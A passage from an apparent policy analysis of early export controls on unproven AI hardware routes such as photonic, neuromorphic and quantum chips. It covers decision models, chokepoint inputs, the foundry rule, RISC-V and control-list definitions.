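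A restriction can have permanent effects too, so irreversibility does not automatically favour caution. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) illustrates this trade-off with a government that can spend $2 billion, which it cannot recover, to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. The pollution disappears at 2% a year, and each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years that figure will change to $10 or $30, with equal probability. By a standard cost-benefit calculation, acting now gains $0.5 billion, but waiting ten years and then acting only if the damage is $30 gains $87 million more. If the pollution disappears at 1% a year instead, acting now is better than waiting by $162 million.

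If the future damage in Pindyck's model is either nothing or $40, the average stays the same but the worst case is worse. Surprisingly, this makes waiting much more attractive, with an advantage of $506 million. The government would act in the bad case anyway, so the gain from waiting is the $2 billion it saves in the good case.

This reasoning holds only if late action still works. In Pindyck's model, a government that waits can stop all further emissions, but a government that waits on an AI route may be unable to recall a published method or copied models. An early control may also have permanent effects, such as closing a start-up or driving a research team abroad. The decision rule should include the first problem as a low *e*₁ and the second as a high *C*₀. The rule already accounts for the option to act later, because the government incurs *C*₁ only if the route matures, so an official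 should not add the value of waiting again.

The rule leaves out the option to lift an early control. If lifting it when the route fails saves 5 of the original 15, the break-even probability falls from 6.8% to 4.7%. But the control would have to let some research continue, or nobody would find out that the route had failed.

### Slow adoption when the harm is uncertain

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar ideas to AI. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, in which case the damage is proportional to how capable it has become, and some sectors cannot switch back to the old one. Society cares only about average outcomes, not about risk itself, and grows more confident in the new technology with each year that passes without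 a disaster.

A sector should adopt the new technology only when its yearly gain exceeds the loss from being stuck with it, multiplied by the currently estimated probability that a disaster is coming at some point, the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and the chance that the sector could not switch back. In the paper's example, these three values start at 20%, 5% and 50%, so the gain must exceed 0.5% of the loss. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated probability that one is coming has fallen to about 8%, and more sectors can safely adopt. The best path starts slowly and speeds up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

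A better technology should spread more slowly, odd as that seems, because its potential damage also grows faster and because a few years' delay hardly reduces the total value of such large future gains. However, the size of the effect depends heavily on the discount rate, which is 4%. Yearly damage of 1 that grows at 2.6% has a present value of 1 / (0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If it grows at 3.8%, the value is 500. The 60-year figure therefore results in large part from a growth rate very close to the discount rate. The effect also reverses if the damage is small compared with what the technology produces. Acemoglu and Lensman call their paper a first attempt and advise caution in interpreting it.

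Their most questionable assumption for unproven routes is that society learns about the danger as time passes, however little anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms appear only through use, and often reaches the opposite conclusion. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30% chance that it also does harm of 4 in each. Using it fully in the first period has an expected loss of 0.2 but reveals whether it is harmful. If people can then stop, the second period has an expected gain of 0.7, so the experiment is worthwhile. If they cannot stop, the expected loss over both periods is 0.4, and even a smaller trial is not worthwhile. These numbers are illustrative and ignore discounting, but they show that the case for learning by use depends on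 being able to stop.

Officials considering an unproven route need to learn whether it would work and whether very capable AI is dangerous. Only building and testing will show whether photonic chips can train large models, so a ban on that research leaves *p* as uncertain as before. But people can learn about the danger from models trained on ordinary chips, so estimates of *H* can improve even while the route is paused.

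Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend that the regulator limit how far developers may scale up a technology in each period and adjust the limit as evidence arrives. The limit is the pace at which the regulator would scale the technology itself, given what it knows. Developers may go slower. The model assumes that developers know at least as much as the regulator and are more willing to take risks, so if they hold back, they probably have a good reason, and society benefits from their caution. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case across all the ways developers might learn.

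A regulator could apply this approach to photonic processors by capping the size of models trained on them and raising the cap after each round of tests. The proof assumes that the regulator can observe the scale of the technology and enforce the limit, but Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open how to do either.

### Preventive arms control

Officials who distrust invented probabilities can use a set of questions instead. German peace researchers developed one for preventive arms control, which means limiting a military technology before armed forces adopt it. The physicist Jürgen Altmann sets out four steps in *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005). Researchers analyse what the technology could do, study how armed forces might use it, assess both against a list of criteria, and devise possible limits and ways to verify them.

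The criteria fall into three groups:

- *Law:* Would the technology endanger arms-control treaties, break humanitarian law or help someone build weapons of mass destruction?
- *Stability:* Would it make a surprise attack more tempting, start an arms race or spread easily to other countries?
- *People:* Would it endanger health, the environment, political life or basic services, even in peacetime?

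*Military technology assessment and preventive arms control* (Altmann, 2026) sets a low bar for researchers to start considering limits, since one bad answer is enough. In the 2005 study, practically every military use of nanotechnology gave countries a motive for an arms race. Photonic, neuromorphic and superconducting chips would all probably fail the same test, since any of them might give one country more computing power than its rivals. Altmann admits that some of the scoring is arbitrary.

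The last step is more selective because it involves weighing each limit against civilian uses and working out how inspectors would check it. Altmann feared that tiny battlefield sensors could also be used to spy on civilians. Limits on what a sensor detects or how it transmits data would be hard to verify, so the study proposed banning self-contained sensors smaller than 3 to 5 centimetres, a size limit inspectors could check by eye. For technologies that society needed time to decide on, such as implants that enhance healthy people, it proposed a ten-year moratorium that governments could extend.

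Some AI routes would do badly at this stage. Inspectors could look for photonic processors in a data centre, but they could not see whether a model reasons in words or in hidden numbers. In *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle*, Dickow, Hansel and Mutschler conclude that bans on specific information technologies are hardly achievable for cyberwar, because nobody can satisfactorily define a cyberweapon or verify its use.

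Altmann (2026) lists treaties with preventive elements, including those on nuclear tests, biological weapons and blinding lasers, but concedes that the wider race to improve weapons did not slow significantly. The 2005 study gave a timely warning about armed drones, but it had little effect. The study recommended a general ban on reusable uncrewed armed vehicles when most armed forces had none, but no such ban followed, and many countries now have them.

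The criteria also leave out the chance that a technology will work and what would be lost by restricting it, both of which the decision rule requires. They are useful for deciding which routes deserve a full estimate and for finding dangers that a single figure for *H* would hide, but they are less suited to making the final choice.

### Can anyone know the numbers?

The obvious objection to the rule is that nobody knows *p* or *H*. Even AI researchers' forecasts shift by decades depending on how the question is worded, and a new route has less of a record to base a forecast on.

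An official only needs to judge which side of the break-even point *p* falls on, not its exact value. If reasonable estimates of *p* run from 15% to 40%, restricting is the best choice in the example throughout. If they run from 1% to 15%, no option is best across the whole range, but an official can limit the possible loss by watching, which is at most 5 worse than the best choice, compared with up to 12.8 for restricting and up to 18 for waiting. The rule also shows which disagreements matter. If two advisers put *p* at 2% and 5%, for example, the difference would not change the decision.

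These replies don't remove the problem, because the values of *e*₀ and *e*₁ are also guesses, and the evidence on them is thin. Even after sixty years, historians cannot say how much of the centrifuge's delay came from secrecy. Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof does not help, because it covers a regulator who doesn't know what developers know, and that regulator still needs its own starting estimate of the danger.

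### Very large harms

If *H* is large enough, the rule seems to justify restricting almost anything. With *H* at 100,000 and the other numbers unchanged, the break-even probability is 0.07%, or about one in 1,300. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone might choose a far higher *H*. Including the option to watch doesn't solve this problem, because a very large *H* also lowers the probability at which restricting beats watching.

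One reply is that *H* counts only to the extent that early control would reduce it. If half of the harm would arrive through another route anyway, restricting this one prevents half as much. In the original example, that lowers the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 and raises the break-even probability from 6.8% to 12.5%. For a route with many substitutes, the gap may be close to zero. Supporters of a control should have to explain how it would prevent harm that a later control could not, and what would stop developers from switching to another route.

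Another reply is that a government cannot restrict every candidate at once. If the feared result is the same for all of them (a dangerous AI that existing rules do not cover), then *H* is also the same and cannot be used to decide which to restrict first. The order depends mainly on *p*(*e*₀ − *e*₁) / *C*₀, the harm prevented per unit of cost. A very large *H* supports doing more in total without favoring any particular control.

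### Pressure to act

Officials also have reasons to prefer visible action. If they wait and a route succeeds, everyone can see the mistake, whereas nobody can prove that a restricted route would have failed anyway. They may therefore overstate *p* and ignore costs that fall on small companies. Once a restriction exists, it may be hard to remove. For example, *The negative feedback loop that could “doom” AI*, a commentary critical of regulation, argues that the American environmental review law of 1970 lasted for decades with little improvement after its drawbacks were obvious.

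Fear of acting too late adds to the pressure. An interviewee told the Carnegie Endowment (2019) that policymakers wrongly believe they have no time left to regulate new technologies, and noted that states took more than 40 years to agree on rules for missile exports. But several countries had built large missile forces by then, so the example offers limited reassurance. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm by June 2026. But even if the risk had been 10%, three years without significant harm would have been the likely outcome, and a 10% risk could have been high enough to justify acting.

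The American record suggests that officials can be too passive as well. Although the Commerce Department had a duty to control emerging technologies, it mostly adopted controls that allies had already accepted. Its officials had to satisfy exporters, who complain about a control at once, while the people it might protect don't know that they might benefit.

Written estimates give some protection against both kinds of bias. Before deciding, officials can record their figures for *p*, *H*, *e*₀, *e*₁ and the costs, give reasons for each, and have a separate team argue for the option they are inclined to reject. If they restrict a route at a *p* of 3% after declining to restrict a similar one at 12%, they will have to explain which of the other figures were different.

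## Choosing which hardware input to restrict

A government that decides to restrict an unproven kind of chip still has to choose what to withhold. No finished product exists yet, so the control has to fall on an input. A good target passes four tests:

1. *Need.* The route cannot do without the input, and nothing else would serve.
2. *Supply.* Few companies make it, and their governments would join the control.
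3. *Other uses.* Few other industries depend on it.
4. *Visibility.* Officials can see who buys it and where it goes.

Need, supply and visibility determine how much harm an early control can prevent (*e*₀ in the decision rule). The input's other uses account for much of the control's cost (*C*₀). The table applies these tests to new kinds of chip in general.

| Input | Does the route need it? | Do few suppliers provide it? | Do other industries depend on it? | Can officials see it move? |
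|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | Usually, in small amounts | Sometimes, but often in China | Often, for lasers and power electronics | Poorly, because small packages are easy to smuggle |
| Manufacturing tools | Yes | Yes for the newest tools, no for older ones | Every chipmaker does | Well, because the machines are large and need servicing |
| Factory access | Yes, for production in volume | A few companies at the leading edge, dozens behind it | Yes, but a factory can refuse one order and fill the rest | Well, because every order goes through the factory |
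| Design software | Yes, for complex chips | Three companies sell most of it | Every chip designer does | Partly, because sellers know their customers but people copy software |
| Investment | Mostly at the start | No, because governments can replace private money | Start-ups in related fields do | Partly, because many deals are private |
| People | Yes | Specialists are scarce, but universities train more | Telecommunications companies and universities do | Poorly, because nobody can track what an engineer knows |

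Access to leading factories does best overall, but only for chips that need a leading factory. Photonic chips may not.

### Can China make photonic chips alone?

In October 2024 the leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), which studies competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export controls on photonic chips and the equipment for making them. Their letter cites a reported claim by Sui Jun, president of the Beijing company SinTone, that its photonic chips need only materials and equipment already found in China. The leaders present this as a reason to act, but if it is true, controls on inputs would achieve little.

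The letter's two sources, CSIS's *Controlling Light* and China Brief's *Illuminating the Future*, report a narrower claim. Both quote Sui as saying that photonic chips do not require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, ASML's most precise chip printers, which China cannot import.

Sui is right about that. Photonic chips usually guide infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,500 nanometres, so their channels are several hundred nanometres wide, and a finer printing machine would not make them much smaller. CSIS reports that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, made a photonic chip for Tsinghua University on a decades-old 180-nanometre process. The American company Lightmatter used a 90-nanometre process for its optical parts.

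The broader claim is harder to accept. Silicon barely emits light, so the laser has to be made from another material, usually indium phosphide. DIGITIMES described building lasers into the chip as a crucial gap in China's abilities, although a laboratory in Hubei did it in September 2024. Developers can also attach a separate laser, and *Photonic chip*, from the German China-research institute MERICS, lists lasers and fibre optics among the country's strengths. Washington has no leverage over the raw material either, because China refines most of the world's indium and in February 2025 began requiring export licences for indium phosphide.

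Chinese factories may also be using foreign equipment. The German company Aixtron is the leading maker of the reactors that grow indium phosphide layers, and American and European control lists include reactors of this type. A Chinese factory can keep using the reactors it has but might struggle to buy more.

Photonic devices are also hard to produce in volume. China Brief cites Chinese experts who said that the devices are very sensitive to temperature and manufacturing errors, and that there was no standard way to process thin-film lithium niobate, a crystal that switches light quickly. The status of SinTone's factory is uncertain. The House Select Committee on the CCP says the company built China's first photonic production line in 2023, but CSIS could not establish the factory's status, and China Brief describes a university line in Shanghai, launched in June 2024, as the country's first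 pilot line.

Sui's claim also leaves out the electronics. A photonic processor for large AI models would still need converters, control circuits and a lot of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type made mostly by three companies. The United States has restricted sales of this memory to China since December 2024. That rule may therefore already cover the best chokepoint for photonic computing, at least until Chinese companies can make enough of the memory themselves.

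Lightelligence hopes to use older electronics. Its chief executive said in 2020 that optics would let 28-nanometre electronics, which China can make, match the performance of 7-nanometre ones. The energy figures roughly fit that claim. Lightelligence's PACE accelerator uses about 0.84 picojoules per multiply-accumulate, while Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip, uses about 1.3 at full speed. But the A100's figure covers the whole board, and PACE is far too small to run a large language model.

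### The foundry rule

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. Its customers can lie about how powerful a chip will be. Contracts may prevent the foundry from examining the design, and performance is hard to work out from a design file anyway. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually known as the foundry rule, therefore relies on the production process and the number of transistors, which manufacturers can check.

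The rule applies to logic chips from a process of 16/14 nanometres or below, and to any logic chip with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface instead of lying flat. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, the rule presumes that it is a data-centre AI chip above the control threshold. The exporter can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- *The designer vouches for it.* A designer that the US government has approved certifies that the chip's performance is below the threshold. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Intel. Designers in Taiwan and many allied countries could also vouch for their chips as "authorised" designers, but since April 2026 they have had to apply for approval, and this temporary status ends 180 days after they apply.
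- *The foundry counts the transistors.* It packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and certifies that the package contains fewer than 30 billion.
- *An approved packaging company does the same.*

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

To estimate the number of transistors, the company multiplies the chip's area by the density the process allows. A chip of 400 square millimetres, at 90 million transistors per square millimetre, counts as 36 billion. If that is over the limit, the company may use the design file to count more precisely.

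The foundry rule can cover a new digital design that the performance threshold would miss. Suppose a start-up without approved or authorised status orders a neuromorphic chip with more than 30 billion transistors. The chip's total processing performance (TPP) might be very low, because TPP counts multiply-accumulate steps and spiking circuits mostly just add. Under the foundry rule, the chip would still be presumed to be a controlled AI chip. Small experimental chips fall well below the 30 billion threshold. Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2, for example, has only 2.3 billion transistors.

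An optical chip from a 90- or 180-nanometre line does not trigger the presumption, so whether it applies depends on the electronics packaged with the chip. Lightelligence's Hummingbird uses light to connect 28-nanometre electronic chips, which are also too old to count. Lightmatter has used 12-nanometre electronics, which do count. Lightmatter also developed the processor that Ahmed and colleagues described, which it says contains 50 billion transistors. If most of those are on 12-nanometre chips, a similar processor from an unapproved designer would be presumed controlled, even though its TPP is only about 1,050.

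The rule reaches foundries in Taiwan and South Korea because they depend on American tools and software. It has much less power over a Chinese foundry that makes chips for Chinese customers, as SMIC did for Tsinghua.

### The changes of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security reduced the number of ways that designers in countries that need a licence for advanced AI chips can overcome the presumption. The change affects designers without approved or authorised status and depends on where they or their parent companies are based, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Korean news report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), says that the rule sharply cuts back the route through approved packaging companies. The rule aims to stop Chinese firms from ordering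 advanced chips through shell companies in third countries, but it could hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms.

A low transistor count may therefore no longer be enough for some designers, and American officials will see more unfamiliar digital designs before they leave the factory. The change does not affect optical chips made on old production lines.

The new rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. Another part covers data centres that rent computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that American rules had not previously treated remote access as an export.

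The threshold for remote access is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 750 H100s. Data centres that work together over a network count as one, so a company cannot avoid the limit by spreading its chips across several sites. But the control covers only chips on the relevant part of the control list, so it would not apply to a data centre full of unlisted optical processors.

### Early controls on software and materials

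Governments have already tried controlling inputs early. In December 2021 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to restrict software for designing gate-all-around transistors. In these transistors the gate, which switches the current on and off, completely surrounds the channel. This reduces leakage and lets engineers keep shrinking the transistor. No company was mass-producing chips with these transistors when the members agreed. Samsung announced in June 2022 that it had started, and the United States adopted the control that August.

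Design software was a sensible target because nobody can lay out billions of transistors by hand, and Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of the programs that do it. The control covered only software specially designed for the new transistor, so customers could still buy tools for older ones. Its effect is hard to measure because two months later the United States also restricted the manufacturing equipment that Chinese foundries would have needed.

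American officials later used the same chokepoint much more broadly. In May 2025 they told the three companies to stop selling chip-design software to China without a licence, then dropped the demand in July during trade negotiations. Chinese designers now have a reason to prefer local software even for chips that no rule restricts.

The August 2022 rule also covered two semiconductor materials, gallium oxide and diamond. Devices made from them could withstand higher voltages than silicon devices, which would be useful in radar and power grids, but few were on the market. These materials did badly on the supply test from the beginning because China produces nearly all the world's raw gallium and most of its synthetic diamond. The control could therefore protect little except the skill of making good wafers. In March 2025 a company in Hangzhou announced what it called the world's first 8-inch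 gallium oxide wafer.

China can restrict inputs too. It began requiring licences for gallium exports in August 2023. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) reports new Chinese proposals to restrict exports of AI, biopharmaceutical and solar power technology. An official who applies the supply test should also ask what the other country could withhold in return.

### Money and people

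Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred American investors from funding certain Chinese companies in chips, quantum computing and AI, and have required them to report some other deals. Several of the bans apply to technologies that are not yet commercially competitive. Americans may not fund a Chinese company that develops quantum computers, makes chips with carbon nanotubes, or designs chips to run at 4.5 degrees above absolute zero or colder. The last ban covers most superconducting processors, so it is an early control on one of the unproven AI routes.

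Money is nonetheless a weak chokepoint, because the Chinese government can supply its own. American investors also bring contacts and management advice, which are harder to replace, and the US government gave these benefits as a main reason for the rules. But the rules exempt most purchases of publicly traded shares, so an American fund could generally buy stock in Lightelligence, which is listed in Hong Kong.

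The House Select Committee on the CCP gives Google's 2014 investment in Innolight as an example of what an earlier ban might have stopped. Innolight is a Chinese company that now leads the world in optical modules, which link computers by light. To block the deal on AI grounds, officials would have had to foresee the importance of optical links three years before the transformer was introduced. Blocking it might also have deprived data-centre companies outside China of a useful supplier.

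People are even harder to control. The founder of Lightelligence trained at MIT, and the company started in Boston before establishing itself in Shanghai. Since October 2022, American citizens have needed a licence to help Chinese factories make advanced chips, but a 180-nanometre optical production line does not count as advanced.

### RISC-V, an input that nobody can withhold

RISC-V is an instruction set, the basic commands that software uses to control a processor. Chip designers usually have to license an instruction set from Arm or Intel, but anyone can use RISC-V for free. Chinese companies adopted it partly because no government could cut off their access.

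In 2023, 18 American lawmakers asked the government how it would stop China from dominating RISC-V. A CSET analysis found the threat remote, because specialised AI chips typically use their makers' own instruction sets. RISC-V might matter later, if ordinary processors became powerful enough to need an export licence and China could design them without Western help.

RISC-V fails all four tests. A company that lost access could switch to another instruction set or write its own, as the Chinese chipmaker Loongson has done. The standard is already public, and the organisation that publishes it is in Switzerland, outside direct American control. CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* reports that more than 2 billion chips use RISC-V and that Nvidia puts RISC-V controllers in its own products. Officials also cannot see who reads the published standard.

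The US government could still forbid Americans to help develop the standard. CSET and CSIS both argue that the work would continue without them. Twelve of the organisation's 24 premier members are Chinese and nine are American. American companies would then have to follow a standard they could not influence, pay for another one or move abroad. In 2019 export controls on Huawei drove American firms out of important telecommunications standards groups, and the government later had to create an exemption to let them return.

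In bunniestudios' *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*, the American electronics maker Andrew Huang compares the RISC-V standard to a dictionary, whose words people can also use to write secret documents. Huang's products use a RISC-V processor design from Europe, which gives Huang a commercial interest but also shows that the United States is not the only source of such designs.

Supporters of restrictions have a serious argument, because an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, suggested that RISC-V might save China 20 years of engineering. But a restriction now could not take back what Chinese designers have already learned.

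The Commerce Department said in April 2024 that it was reviewing the security risks of RISC-V. American rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. In September 2025 Senator Mark Warner (2025) made a narrower proposal, asking officials to consider using that power when American firms contribute to open projects that blacklisted Chinese companies help to run. Two such companies, Huawei and Phytium, had seats on the RISC-V board.

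This proposal would restrict something easier to see, because officials can identify a new contribution and the company behind it. But CSIS points out that companies can help write the standard without sharing confidential technology. They keep that technology for the chips they design using the standard. Such a control might therefore exclude American engineers from standards meetings while protecting few secrets from China.

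## Writing the definition and keeping it current

Once a government has decided what to restrict, exporters and customs officers need a definition they can use to check whether a particular machine is covered. The definition can describe how the technology works, set a level of performance, or refer to what people would use it for or what it could do. Each method suits some unproven routes better than others, and all of them go out of date.

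### Naming how a machine works

Western governments already restrict exports of optical computers. Entry 4A004 in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the online edition of the American list, was still in force in August 2026. It covers three kinds of computer and the components specially designed for them:

- *Systolic array computers* let the user control the flow and modification of data at the level of individual logic gates.
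- *Neural computers* imitate neurons, and their hardware can change the weights and numbers of connections between its parts on the basis of earlier data.
- *Optical computers* use light to represent data, and their "computational logic elements" are based on "directly coupled optical devices".

The same three names appear in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Computers*, a section of the group's list from December 1998. The entry is probably older, because the group succeeded COCOM, a Western body that restricted exports to communist countries until it disbanded in 1994, and took over much of COCOM's list. Recent American changes have been small. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made an editorial change to the entry's notes and linked the entry to the new rule on AI chips.

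The optical definition fits today's photonic processors fairly well. In PACE, the 64×64 accelerator, light represents the numbers and passes directly from one optical device to the next during multiplication. An exporter could object that these devices do analogue arithmetic rather than logic, and that electronics handle the steps between multiplications. Chips that use light only to carry data fall outside the definition because their logic is electronic.

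Neuromorphic chips are harder to classify. Intel's Loihi 2 can adjust its weights on the chip in response to recent spikes, which matches most of the neural definition, but the definition also requires hardware that can change the number of connections. IBM's TrueNorth, a spiking chip from 2014, meets the first half of the definition because it imitates neurons. It fails the second half because it runs networks that developers have trained elsewhere and cannot change its own weights. An ordinary GPU also changes weights during training, but in software.

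The legal definition of "systolic" does not match the engineering term well. Engineers use the term for a grid of simple processors that pass data to their neighbours in a steady rhythm. The best-known example is Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an AI accelerator whose first version had a grid of 256×256 multipliers. The legal definition requires that users can control data at the level of logic gates, which TPU users cannot do because the wiring is fixed. A field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the buyer can rewire, comes closer to the legal definition even though it need not contain a systolic array. A lawyer who read only the name of the entry would wrongly include the TPU and exclude the gate array.

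Entry 4A004 sets no minimum performance, so a small research machine needs a licence for export to China just as a powerful one does. A related entry covers software specially designed to develop or produce these computers. Together, the entries have served as an early control on photonic and neuromorphic computing for more than 25 years. They have not stopped China from building its own photonic processors, and there is little evidence on whether they slowed it down. They have also cost exporters very little, because so few optical computers are for sale.

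### A letter about a missing entry

In their October 2024 letter, the two leaders of the House Select Committee on the CCP warned that the American list "potentially does not include any reference to or mention of photonics equipment or products". They accepted that an entry for lasers probably covered some equipment, but thought the list likely did not cover photonic chips or hybrids of photonics and electronics, and they did not mention entry 4A004.

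They also overlooked a newer entry for certain electro-optic modulators, which imprint an electrical signal on a beam of light. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) added it to cover parts that carry analogue radio signals over optical fibre. BIS expected only about ten extra licence applications a year.

The list does mention photonics, contrary to the two congressmen's suspicion, but they had found a real gap. The 1990s definition of an optical computer may not cover a package that combines an interferometer mesh with digital electronics, and it clearly does not cover optical links between ordinary chips.

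They proposed adding silicon photonics equipment and products to the list by name. That would be much broader than 4A004, because "silicon photonics" describes how a company makes a device, not what the device does. The term covers transceivers in ordinary data centres as well as processors that calculate with light. A drafter who wants to restrict photonic computing without disrupting telecommunications should name the function, as 4A004 does.

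### Counting qubits

Governments can set a performance limit for a technology that does not yet do much useful work, as they have for quantum computers. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, its counterpart to ordinary bits. A common operation, the controlled-NOT (C-NOT) gate, flips one qubit depending on the state of another, but sometimes produces an error. The American entry, 4A906, bases its limit on a combination of the number of working qubits and the average error rate of this gate.

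| Working qubits | Needs a licence if the error rate is at most |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | Any error rate |

The error rate matters because errors accumulate. If each gate fails 0.01% of the time, a calculation with 1,000 gates has a 90% chance of finishing without an error (0.9999^1000). At a 0.6% failure rate, the chance is about 0.2% (0.994^1000).

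Several countries adopted this limit in 2024 with matching wording. DFN's *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* dates the official documents to February in France, April in Britain, May in Canada and July in Germany, and suggests that the governments had negotiated in secret. Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations* reports that *New Scientist* asked dozens of countries for the reasoning but did not learn it. Britain replied that explaining the limit would put national security at risk. Christopher Monroe of the quantum computing company IonQ said he had "no idea who determined the logic behind these numbers".

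Quantum computers don't become dangerous at 34 qubits. One large server can simulate 34 qubits exactly, because the 2^34 complex numbers this takes fill about 275 gigabytes of memory at 16 bytes each. DFN similarly objects that the limits cover machines too weak for practical use, and guesses that governments were worried about later machines that could break today's encryption.

The United States did publish a reason when it adopted the limit in September. *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that the number of qubits measures progress in engineering and the error rate measures the quality of the qubits. Neither number is enough alone, because a small machine with excellent qubits may be easier to scale up than a large one with poor qubits. Larger machines can also tolerate more errors, because they have spare qubits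 for correcting them. This explains why the table sets different error rates for different numbers of qubits, but not why it starts at 34 qubits instead of 30 or 50, except that BIS expected a "near-term generation" of machines to reach that level.

The limit was set slightly ahead of the technology. Quantinuum's H2, one of the most accurate machines of mid-2024, had 56 qubits and an error rate of roughly 0.15%. It would have needed a licence only if its error rate had been about fifteen times lower. Setting an early control slightly ahead of the technology is sensible because it covers the next products without restricting existing ones.

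Huber (2024), in *Technology Controls to Contain China’s Quantum Ambitions Are Here*, argues that controls on quantum technology come too early. Researchers are still testing superconducting circuits, trapped ions, neutral atoms, photons and other ways to build a qubit. Some of these will fail, so restricting them is "a wasteful shot in the dark". Small companies also struggle with export law. A researcher in China told Huber that a few good PhDs could develop replacements for most components within a few years. Some people in Hefei, the centre of Chinese quantum research, saw the restrictions as helpful because laboratories that could no longer buy foreign amplifiers had begun testing local ones.

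A performance limit partly answers this. The table applies to every kind of qubit, so officials did not have to guess which kind would succeed, although the entry exempts quantum annealers, which work on a different principle. Huber's point about substitutes is stronger because it concerns whether a control can work at all, and rewording the definition can't fix that problem.

BIS also set performance limits on inputs. It restricted refrigerators that provide at least 600 milliwatts of cooling within 0.1 degrees of absolute zero for more than 48 hours. Basic research tends to use weaker refrigerators, while teams that build large quantum computers use the most powerful ones. BIS concedes that the distinction isn't clear-cut, but the limit at least lets most small laboratories continue their work.

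### Counting operations

An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its Total Processing Performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. That is more than three times the main limit of 4,800 in the American rule on AI chips. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

A hypothetical optical chip that performs 1,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, slightly more than the H100, would have a TPP of only 4,000. Optical chips work best with low-precision numbers, and a route that relies on lower precision also lowers its chips' TPP.

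Besides chips over the main limit, the strictest controls also cover data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, but under the eCFR text, only the area of logic dies (separate pieces of silicon) made with non-planar transistors counts. Optical parts are usually made with older, planar processes, in which case their area does not count.

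This has odd results for the invented chip, assuming that officials accept that it contains a "digital processing unit" in the first place:

| Electronics packaged with the optical parts | Area that counts | Performance density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mm² on a 12-nanometre process | 200 mm² | 20 | Strictest controls |
| 1,000 mm² on a 12-nanometre process | 1,000 mm² | 4 | Lower tier of controls |
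| Any amount on a 28-nanometre process | None | Cannot be calculated | Unclear, because the entry has no rule for zero area |

BIS wrote the density test to stop companies from splitting a powerful chip into several weaker ones. The test works well for ordinary chips, whose modern transistors do the calculating, but an optical chip's result depends on supporting electronics that do little of the calculating.

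The bit length is uncertain too. For TPP, it is the length of the longer of the two numbers that the chip multiplies. If the optical chip multiplied 4-bit weights by 8-bit inputs, its TPP would be 8,000 instead of 4,000. But light in a mesh has no bit length, only a strength that noise makes harder to read, so the maker could say that an 8-bit converter delivers 4 useful bits. Another part of the same list already addresses this problem for analogue-to-digital converters. It counts the bits that come out and expressly ignores the "effective number of bits", which allows for noise. BIS could apply the same rule to optical and in-memory processors.

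Once a threshold is published, companies can also design products to stay just under it. After the 2023 revision, Nvidia made the H20 for Chinese customers. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 where the next tier begins. A company developing a new kind of processor could design it to stay under the threshold from the start.

In 2024 BIS replaced a control based on mechanism with one based on performance. It deleted an old entry for "neural network integrated circuits" on the grounds that the AI chip rule now covered such chips. The new rule does cover powerful ones, but a small neuromorphic chip with a low TPP, which the old entry would have covered by name, now needs a licence only if officials consider it a component of a "neural computer" under 4A004. The change made sense for mature chips, but it slightly weakened the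 control on less mature ones.

### Defining by purpose or capability

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise never to develop or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, whatever the agents' "origin or method of production". The treaty contains no list of organisms and no measurements. Genetic engineering was barely possible when diplomats wrote it, yet the treaty needed no amendment to cover weapons made that way, and it would also cover a weapon made from mirror bacteria.

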